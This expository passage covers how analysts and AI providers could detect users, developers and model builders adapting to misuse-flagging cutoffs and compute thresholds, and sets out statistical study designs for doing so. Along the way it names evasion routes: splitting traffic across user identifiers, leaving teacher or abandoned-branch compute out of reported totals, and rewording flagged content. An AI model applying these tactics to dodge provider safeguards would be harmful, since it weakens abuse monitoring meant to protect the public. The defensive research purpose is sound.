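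A developer can limit the damage by attaching a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user, to each request. When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it blocks that user's identifier and can't currently unblock it. It applies these blocks to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models that the company rates High or Critical for hacking ability. If suspicious activity exceeds "defined thresholds", a developer that sends no user identifiers can temporarily lose access for its whole organisation. If the developer sends them, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Customers whose requests OpenAI does not retain face an extra check and may get an error for any single request that looks suspicious.

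Anthropic and Google publish less detail. Anthropic warns developers when violations across their entire account reach certain thresholds, and it can put a whole organisation on hold. According to Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*, developers can choose whether to send user IDs, which help the company pinpoint violations. Under Google's *Abuse monitoring* policy, staff may review a consistently suspicious project. Google may then contact the developer, limit or suspend access, or close the account as a last resort. The policy doesn't mention identifiers for individual users. None of the three companies gives a numerical cutoff.

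### A count instead of a score

To test whether developers are staying under such a cutoff, an analyst needs a running variable for each organisation, and the natural one is a count of high-risk requests over time. Suppose a provider warns any organisation that sends 20 of them in a week. (The number is invented.)

A developer would find it hard to hold its count at 19. If it tightens its safeguards until it expects 15 high-risk requests a week, and the requests arrive independently, the count will still reach 20 or more by chance in about one week in eight. Because this control is only partial, the distribution of counts would have no step at 20. For exact control, the developer would need to know the cutoff and keep a tally that matched the provider's. OpenAI's customers without data retention come closest, because they can count their errors, but they don't know the cutoff either.

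Organisations are also far fewer than requests. An analyst needs 7,500 organisations on each side of the cutoff to detect a 10 percent step, by the earlier rule of 75/θ² units per side. With 100 per side, the test has 80 percent power only if the density just below the cutoff is at least about 2.4 times the density just above it. Adding weeks of data helps less than it seems to, because an app's traffic tends to be similar from one week to the next.

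Enforcement also distorts the counts. If the provider cut off every organisation at its twentieth high-risk request, those that would have sent more would all have a count of exactly 20, and none would have a higher count. OpenAI usually gives organisations seven days' grace, which makes the distortion less extreme, but the warning an organisation receives still affects its later requests.

Developers also supply the user identifiers, so they decide how the provider groups their traffic. If one user sends 24 high-risk requests under two identifiers, the provider sees two users with 12 each, both well below the cutoff of 20, much as someone might split a bank payment to stay under a reporting threshold. OpenAI asks developers to keep each user's identifier stable and to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, but it relies on them to do so.

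Honest developers can also produce a shortage above the cutoff that looks like evasion. A developer that receives a warning may start sending identifiers, as OpenAI recommends. If an analyst then tests only the organisations that send none, many of those that exceeded the cutoff will have left the sample.

### Developers who screen their own traffic

Providers encourage developers to filter requests themselves. Anthropic advises them to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break its rules, and offers a free tool that detects potentially harmful prompts in real time. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers use its moderation endpoint or their own filter.

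A developer's filter that blocks requests at the provider's own cutoff leaves a step in the density there. If developers who account for 30 percent of traffic drop every request that the provider's classifier would flag, θ is ln 0.7, or −0.36. Evasion would produce the same θ if about 18 percent of the requests just above the cutoff moved to just below it.

The step depends on both parties using the same score. If a developer screens with a different classifier, the requests it drops will have a range of scores on the provider's scale, so the density will fall gradually. The step also depends on when the developer filters. OpenAI can return moderation scores together with a generated answer, but a developer who filters at that stage leaves no gap in OpenAI's records, because OpenAI has already received the request.

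Google lets developers block model responses rated high for harm, medium and above, or low and above, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. Some developers can also turn off automatic blocking and apply their own rules to the scores. If Google's records left out blocked responses, the recorded scores of every developer with the same setting would have a gap starting at the same level. Google knows each developer's setting, so it could test each group separately. Google says it rounds the scores to one decimal, which would leave only eleven possible values and make an ordinary density test useless, but its sample output shows many more digits.

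Google may also keep more flagged items than unflagged ones, the problem described earlier. When its classifiers detect suspicious activity, Google Cloud may log a customer's prompts and keep them for up to 30 days. But under the Gemini API policy, Google keeps all prompts for 55 days.

### Laws with a compute threshold

Model developers face published cutoffs. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will be met.

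Staying below 10²⁵ doesn't guarantee an exemption, because the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. A developer above the threshold can also argue that its model is an exception. Both rules weaken the incentive to stop just short. But the penalties are large. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

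California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027 and that an Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027. Executive Order 14110 had set a federal reporting rule at 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

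New York's law covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller companies have little reason to avoid its threshold, so an analyst looking for evasion would have to exclude them, which would shrink the sample further.

### Precise control but few models

Because developers measure and report compute themselves, it is closer to the cryptocurrency trades that bunched just under 1,000 dollars than to a misuse score of 0.79, which a classifier assigns.

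By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ operations after about 16.7 trillion tokens. If the developer stops at 16.5 trillion, the total is 9.9 × 10²⁴. Because developers know the cutoff and can control the total this precisely, evasion should produce a sharp spike in the number of models just below the cutoff, the pattern a density test detects best.

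There are too few models for the test. It needs about 160 near the threshold on each side to detect even a doubling of the density, which would mean that a third of the models that would otherwise have been just above the threshold had moved below it. The research group Epoch AI has identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵, in a list that stops in mid-2025, and can't confidently rule out another 22. It gives compute estimates for 25 of the 33, and only nine of those estimates are less than twice the threshold.

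The number is growing quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number of models above both thresholds. Epoch AI's projection, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), covers only notable models, such as those that are widely used or highly cited, and counts all versions built on one training run as a single model.

| Threshold | Date | Models above it | Source |
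|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | Mid-2025 | 33 identified | Epoch AI |
| 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10²⁶ | April 2025 | about 2 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | about 30 (range 10 to 80) | Epoch AI |
| 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 45 to 148 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10²⁶ | Start of 2030 | over 200 | Epoch AI |

Even the highest of these forecasts would probably leave too few models close to a threshold, because the totals include models far above it.

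A tight spike could still show up in a much smaller sample. If nine of the ten models closest to the threshold were below it, ten flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2 percent of the time. But this test requires accurate compute figures for each model, which outsiders often don't have. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations could easily appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 2.2 × 10²⁵. When Epoch AI checked the method on models with known compute, the estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10²⁵, above the threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴.

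An analyst's assumptions can also move a model across the compute threshold. Epoch AI calculated that Inflection-2.5 was trained with 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It then raised the estimate to 10²⁵ because the model outperformed its predecessor, for which the developer had reported 10²⁵.

Official notifications would be more accurate, but they come only from developers whose models meet the threshold. Any spike would be below it, among models whose developers don't have to notify anyone. The Commission can request information from providers of general-purpose models, so it could collect the missing figures to run such a test.

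### Gaming the accounting

A developer can also get below a threshold by changing what it counts. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) are most concerned about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. If the rules ignore the compute used to train the teacher, they greatly understate what the new model took to build. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, one of its teachers.

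Guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, allowed developers to leave out the teacher model's compute, while the European Commission's 2025 draft guidelines included it. Casper and colleagues would count all the resources a developer uses to produce the final system, including those used on abandoned training branches, but exempt work done only to reduce risks to society. They would also require itemised reports and set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that developers could not evade the thresholds by substituting one for the other.

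Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how much training compute such techniques can save. Reusing an existing model, for example by distillation, can reduce the training compute needed for a given ability by a factor of up to about ten. A developer can also train a smaller model and let it compute for longer when it answers. Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute for answers typically reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. The EU threshold doesn't count compute used for answers.

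These methods would leave different traces in the density. Omitting an abandoned branch might lower a reported total from 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations to 9.9 × 10²⁴ and add to a spike just below the 10²⁵ threshold. Distillation could instead replace a model that needed 3 × 10²⁵ operations with one that needs 3 × 10²⁴, far below the threshold. That would leave a shortage of models above the threshold but no spike just below it, so a smooth density there wouldn't rule out gaming.

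So far, the argument that developers game these thresholds is based on their incentives. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who wrote in 2024 that the EU threshold "incentivizes providers to optimize models to fall under the threshold". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* gives a similar warning, though Cohere develops models and has an interest in how governments regulate them.

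No published study appears to have shown bunching below either threshold. A few models fall just short of 10²⁵, including Meta's video model Movie Gen, by the company's own figure. But some models would land there by chance, and a developer that trains a smaller model to stay under the threshold has broken no rule.

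## Study designs that detect adaptation better

A provider can learn more about adaptation than an outside researcher because it controls the cutoff and can read the posts. Some of the designs this allows don't need a jump in the density, so they can also detect adaptation by people who only partly control their scores.

### Testing scores where nothing happens

The easiest addition to a density test is to repeat it at placebo cutoffs, scores where the service takes no action. If the density jump θ is −0.10 at the real cutoff but often just as large at the placebo cutoffs, it probably comes from the classifier or from bends in the density.

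Researchers normally use placebo cutoffs to check outcomes. In the Turkish election data, Cattaneo and colleagues looked for false effects at margins of −5 to 5 percentage points, although only crossing zero changes who becomes mayor. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) advises running these tests separately on units below and above the real cutoff, so that a real jump can't contaminate them.

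With a bandwidth of 0.05, each test takes up 0.10 of the scale, so a flagging service with a cutoff of 0.80 has room for only eight independent placebo tests below the cutoff and two above. Even if the real cutoff has the largest of the eleven jumps relative to its standard error, chance alone would produce that result one time in eleven. The placebo test centred on 0.75 also includes any posts that users have moved to just below 0.80.

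The comparison assumes that irregularities are about as likely at 0.80 as elsewhere. If the classifier tends to output round scores, the placebo cutoffs should be round numbers too. Placebo tests also can't rule out a cause that operates only at 0.80, such as a developer's filter or missing records.

### Moving the cutoff without notice

The provider can narrow down the cause by moving the cutoff. Suppose it lowers the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.75 and tells nobody:

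- If the classifier or a developer's filter caused the jump, the jump stays at 0.80.
- If missing records caused it, the jump moves to 0.75 at once. It also moves almost at once if users reword posts after a flag, because they react to the flag and don't need to know the cutoff.
- If users aim for a score they believe is safe, their posts stay just below 0.80 at first. The service now flags those posts, and the pile-up moves below 0.75 as the users learn.

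A delayed move is therefore the best evidence that people had learned the old cutoff. Raising a cutoff is less informative, because people whose posts already pass get no sign that anything has changed. The Danish bank's comparison, made after it withdrew a threshold, had the same weakness.

A change in what people know can be as useful for detecting adaptation as a change in the cutoff. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied a Colombian poverty score that decided who could receive benefits such as health insurance. After local officials learned the scoring formula, a sharp jump appeared in the density exactly at the eligibility threshold. A jump caused by the formula itself should have been there from the start.

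Before-and-after comparisons assume that nothing else changed at the same time. According to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, Meta temporarily lowered its classifiers' removal thresholds for content from Israel and Gaza after the attacks of 7 October 2023. An analyst could compare that content with posts from other regions, but the war also changed what people in Israel and Gaza were posting. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls outside changes like the war exogenous, and changes that a deployed model causes endogenous. A provider can make the two less likely to coincide by choosing the date of a threshold change at random.

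A lower cutoff also means more false flags. In the invented set of 10,000 posts, moving the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.75 would add about 149 posts to the 405 already flagged. If the classifier is calibrated, about 33 of the extra posts break no rule.

### Giving accounts different cutoffs

A provider can assign cutoffs to accounts at random, for example 0.70 to half of them and 0.80 to the other half, so that the comparison doesn't rely on dates. If nobody adapted, the two groups would have the same distribution of scores apart from chance. Each group therefore provides the counterfactual distribution for the other, and the analyst doesn't have to fit a curve or assume that the density is smooth.

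Suppose each group has 50,000 accounts. After two months, the provider looks at one post from each account and finds that 3.6 percent of the 0.70 group score between 0.70 and 0.80, against 4.0 percent of the 0.80 group. That is 1,800 accounts against 2,000. The standard error of the difference is

√[0.038 × 0.962 × (1/50,000 + 1/50,000)] = 0.0012,

so z = 0.004/0.0012, or about 3.3. Chance would produce a difference at least this large about once in a thousand experiments.

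This design can reveal adaptation that leaves no jump in the density at the cutoff. Suppose some users aim for a score 0.05 below their cutoff and miss by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. About 16% of them score between 0.70 and 0.80 if their cutoff is 0.70, and about 68% do if it is 0.80. About 380 such users in each group, less than 1% of accounts, would produce the whole difference in the example, and the density would be smooth at both cutoffs.

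The analyst should choose the 0.70 to 0.80 range before seeing the data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which the bank study used, compares whole distributions and, with groups of this size, would need a difference of about 0.86 percentage points to detect a change. If the missing 0.4 percent had all moved below 0.70, the test would probably not detect the shift.

The analyst should also choose each account's post by date, not by highest score, because of the feedback that Hait describes. Accounts that have stopped posting should stay in the total of 50,000. Otherwise, if the stricter cutoff drives some people away, the analyst will be comparing different kinds of users.

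### Separating the cutoff from the flag

The difference between the groups includes more than attempts to stay below a cutoff. The 0.70 group receives more flags, and a flag may make people more careful even if they don't know that posts are scored.

*Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* uses a scholarship experiment in Malawi to try to separate these effects. Some students, chosen at random, could win about $9.70 if they scored in the top 15 percent on an exam in June 2015. The control group could win nothing. Among sixth-graders close to the cutoff, receiving the money raised scores on a test the following March, but competing for it lowered those scores by more than twice as much, perhaps because the target discouraged students. An ordinary comparison of students just above and just below the cutoff would have found only the benefit of receiving the money.

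To measure the effect of competing, the analyst must know which control students correspond to the scholarship students near the cutoff. The main analysis assumes rank invariance, meaning that a threshold may raise or lower scores but doesn't change their order. This may be roughly true of exams but is unlikely for flags, because a user who rewords a post moves below others who don't. A weaker version of the assumption lets ranks change as long as they stay the same on average near the cutoff, and gives a range instead of a single estimate. Comparing 3.6 with 4.0 percent requires no assumption about ranks, but it measures only the combined effect.

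A provider could also randomise what it tells people. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, did this with 1,557 participants in the Kenyan phone experiment. In some weeks, they paid participants a randomly chosen amount for a single behaviour, such as sending texts, and used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to fake. In later weeks, when the app rewarded predicted traits such as a high income, only some participants saw the formula. Revealing the formula made ordinary predictions about 23 percent less accurate on average. For formulas designed to allow for gaming, the loss was about 8 percent. A provider could use a similar experiment to measure how much publishing its cutoff would reduce accuracy, although a neural network that scores text has no short formula to publish.

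### Accounts that share information

Comparing the groups assumes that each account responds only to its own cutoff. If users share what they learn, both groups may settle on the same safe score, which shrinks the difference between them even though everyone is adapting. A person with an account in each group may post the riskier content from the account with the more lenient cutoff, which creates a difference without any rewording.

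*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) reports that, to limit learning between conditions in Kenya, nobody who had seen the formula for a trait later received a hidden-formula challenge for the same trait. People could still talk to each other. A provider can go further by assigning the same cutoff to all accounts it can link, such as those in one organisation, but this reduces power. With 20 accounts per organisation and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as large, and z in the example falls from 3.3 to 2.4.

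Varying the cutoff may also change the behaviour that the provider wants to measure. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) shows that hiding a fixed classifier stops helping once people pool what they learn. Choosing among classifiers at random can still deter gaming, because people don't know which one they face. If users realise that cutoffs vary, they may therefore adapt less than usual, and the experiment would understate how much they adapt to a single cutoff.

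A study can also give everyone the same cutoff but switch it weekly between 0.70 and 0.80. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested a more drastic form of switching on simulated data. The method divides the data into blocks, gives every item in a block the same decision whatever the model would predict, and swaps the decisions after a fixed period. If the number of items in a block rises or falls depending on the decision, the decisions must be affecting the data, because outside changes should not follow the swaps.

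The method detected this feedback more often when the periods were longer, because the effect had more time to build up. Weekly switching could therefore miss people who take a month to adjust. In runs without feedback, the method raised false alarms up to 20 percent of the time. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this promising, but they had set the test to allow 1 percent. No real service could flag posts regardless of their scores, and switching between two cutoffs changes the decision only for posts that score between them.

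### What the higher cutoff lets through

If a service normally uses a cutoff of 0.70, every account in the 0.80 group can post content that the service would otherwise stop. In the example, 2,000 of the sampled posts score between 0.70 and 0.80, and with a calibrated classifier about 1,500 of them break the rules. The real total would be larger, because the example counts only one post per account.

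If the normal cutoff is 0.80, the experiment lets through no extra posts. The stricter group has 1,800 more flagged posts in the sample, about 450 of them innocent. For categories such as weapons or self-harm, a provider should probably only lower the cutoff and accept the false flags. For mild insults, it could reasonably raise or lower it.

### Checking scores against a second measure

The designs so far don't show whether the reworded posts still break the rules. To find out, a provider can draw random samples of posts at each score, have people label the posts without seeing the scores, and plot the share of violations against the score. Without adaptation, the share should rise smoothly. If people disguise violations to get them past the cutoff, violations should be unusually common just below it.

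How clear this pattern is depends on whose posts move. In the 10,000 invented posts, if the classifier is calibrated, about 45 of the 57 posts between 0.78 and 0.80 are violations, as are about 44 of the 54 posts between 0.80 and 0.82. The table shows the effect of moving 20 posts from the upper bar to the lower one.

| The 20 posts that move | Violations just below | Violations just above |
|---|---|---|
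| None move | 79% | 81% |
| 20 disguised violations | 84% | 71% |
| 16 disguised violations and 4 innocent posts | 79% | 82% |
| 20 violations that the authors removed | 58% | 71% |

In the third row, violators and innocent users are equally likely to reword, and 16 violations escape while the plot looks almost normal. The audit detects disguised violations only if the posts that move contain a higher share of violations than the posts already at the score they move to. It works best together with a density test, which would detect the movement but not what the posts contain.

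The number of labels needed depends on the share of flags that are correct. Suppose 5 percent of the posts just above the cutoff move just below it, and all of them are disguised violations. If about 80 percent of posts near the cutoff already break the rules, that share has little room to rise, and the provider needs about 6,300 labels on each side for 80 percent power. If only 20 percent do, violations become 24 percent of posts below the cutoff and 16 percent above, and fewer than 400 labels on each side are enough.

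Adaptation that produces no jump at the cutoff can also show up in the labels, as a broad excess of violations below the cutoff. To recognise this excess, the analyst needs to know how common violations were at each score before people adapted, for example from labelled posts that predate the cutoff. The labels won't reveal the adaptation if the disguise also fools human readers.

Instead of labels, the provider can use a second score that users cannot adapt to, perhaps from a private model that it never uses for enforcement. But this score would be little use if it reacted to the same wording as the first, because one edit could lower both.

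The consequences of a post may be harder to manipulate. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (2025) estimates, without audits, how much people misreport. It uses data from a setting where nobody had a reason to lie, and assumes that a false report, unlike a real change, doesn't affect the outcomes that the reported trait causes. The same idea could apply to the replies a post receives. If an author really tones down a threat, the replies should become calmer, while a coded threat that its target understands should still provoke the usual response. But a disguise that the target doesn't understand would also calm the replies.

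A measure from before the post can show whether different kinds of people are on each side of the cutoff. A flag can't change how many violations an account committed last month, so a jump in that number at the cutoff points to sorting. *Placebo Discontinuity Design* (2025) uses such jumps to correct estimates of a treatment's effect. If accounts just below the cutoff averaged 0.10 more past violations, and each past violation was associated with 0.5 more future violations, sorting would account for 0.05 of the difference in later violations. The method multiplies the jump by a weight like the 0.5 here and subtracts the result from the ordinary estimate.

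The audit measures adaptation best if it carries no punishment, because people may also adapt to an audit with penalties. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies audits as a deterrent and treats the chance of detection and the size of the penalty as separate choices. It also raises the concern that honest applicants flagged by a classifier could be falsely accused. The same concern would apply to innocent users who reword a post.

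### Letting the jump vary between users

A provider may also want to know which users are sorting. It could run a separate density test for each group, but if accounts with past flags are also older and post more, for example, separate tests can't show which of these characteristics matters.

Tokdar, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Density Discontinuity Regression*, estimate the effects of several characteristics together. They make the log density jump a function of characteristics x₁, x₂ and so on:

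θ(x) = max(0, α₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …).

Each coefficient α measures how much the jump grows with one characteristic when the others stay the same. The method also estimates a smooth density for each combination of characteristics, which helps distinguish a jump from a steep slope. It is Bayesian, meaning it updates a rough prior distribution for the coefficients with the data. For a flag, the analyst would reverse the scale, because the method is designed for an excess above the threshold.

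Tokdar and colleagues applied the method to 19,741 shareholder votes on proposals from company managers, most of which needed 50 percent to pass. Managers can campaign for a proposal or withdraw one likely to fail. For a proposal with average characteristics, the density just above 50 percent was about 2.4 times the density just below it. The average ratio was 5.6 when an influential advisory firm opposed the proposal and 2.2 when it didn't. The jump was smaller at companies followed by more financial analysts.

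The results for company size show why it helps to estimate the effects together. Separate tests gave ratios of 2.3 for small companies, 4.5 for medium ones and 1.6 for large ones, with no clear trend. When the model held analyst coverage constant, larger companies had larger jumps. But this result is fragile. Tokdar and colleagues fitted the model to four ranges of votes around the threshold, and the 95 percent interval for company size excluded zero only in the range that their selection rule chose.

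The method needs a lot of data. In one simulation, the typical density ratio was about 1.6 and the model's assumed shape was exactly right. The method still confirmed a positive baseline jump in only 54 percent of samples with 5,000 units, but it did so in all samples with 20,000. The simulations put the threshold in the middle of the scale, while a flagging cutoff usually has far fewer units near it.

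A provider could include past flags, account age and access to a public scoring tool among the characteristics. If the jump were much larger for people with access to the tool, they would probably be checking drafts privately. But the formula can't produce a jump in the unexpected direction, which account suspensions, for example, can cause, so the analyst should check for that first. Like an ordinary density test, the method misses people who adapt without causing a jump.

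### Ranking agents by willingness to game

Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, compare agents without using a cutoff. Their main example is American health insurers, which receive more public money for customers with more diagnoses and may therefore report false ones. If d* is the true share of an insurer's customers with a disease, the insurer reports the share d that maximises

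R(d) − λc(d − d*),

where R is the payment, c is the cost of exaggerating and λ is the insurer's reluctance to game. A low λ means that the insurer exaggerates more.

To illustrate the problem, Chang and colleagues set R(d) = d and c equal to the square of the exaggeration. The best report is then d* + 1/(2λ). Insurer A has a true rate of 5 percent and a λ of 10, so it reports 10 percent. Insurer B has a true rate of 12 percent and a λ of 30, so it reports about 13.7 percent. Insurer A exaggerates three times as much as Insurer B but reports a lower rate.

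An auditor who sees only the reports can't work out λ. A's 10 percent could be entirely false, which would imply a λ of 5, or entirely true, which would imply an infinite λ. For B, the lowest possible λ is about 3.7. Ranking the insurers by these lower limits would wrongly make B look worse.

The auditor can still rank the insurers by comparing what each would report for the same customers. For A's customers, B would report 5 + 1.7 = 6.7 percent, less than A's 10 percent, so A has the lower λ. In practice, the auditor estimates this by comparing similar customers of different insurers. This works only if the data include every relevant difference between customers, any type of customer could be with any insurer, and gaming explains any remaining difference.

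In simulations with 20 agents, Chang and colleagues measured what share of the five worst offenders an auditor would catch by checking the seven agents that a method ranked highest. When the agents served very different populations, the auditor caught 86 percent on average with the best causal method and 52 percent with an outlier-detection method. When the populations were alike, the causal method had no advantage.

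The evidence from real data is weak. Chang and colleagues ranked American states by how readily healthcare providers diagnosed diabetes, using records of 37,893 people in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. They compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's healthcare. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which might be expected to game more. The strongest was 0.29, with a p-value of 0.036, and the other four had p-values above 0.05. With 104 comparisons, chance alone would produce about five p-values below 0.05.

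A model provider could rank developers in a similar way, by comparing how often it flags requests from apps with similar users and purposes. A developer with unusually few flags might be helping users evade the classifier, or might have good safeguards. The ranking can't distinguish the two, but it can help the provider decide whose requests to label first. Chang and colleagues warn that such rankings could lead to unfounded accusations, and recommend a trial period in which auditors see the results but don't act on them.
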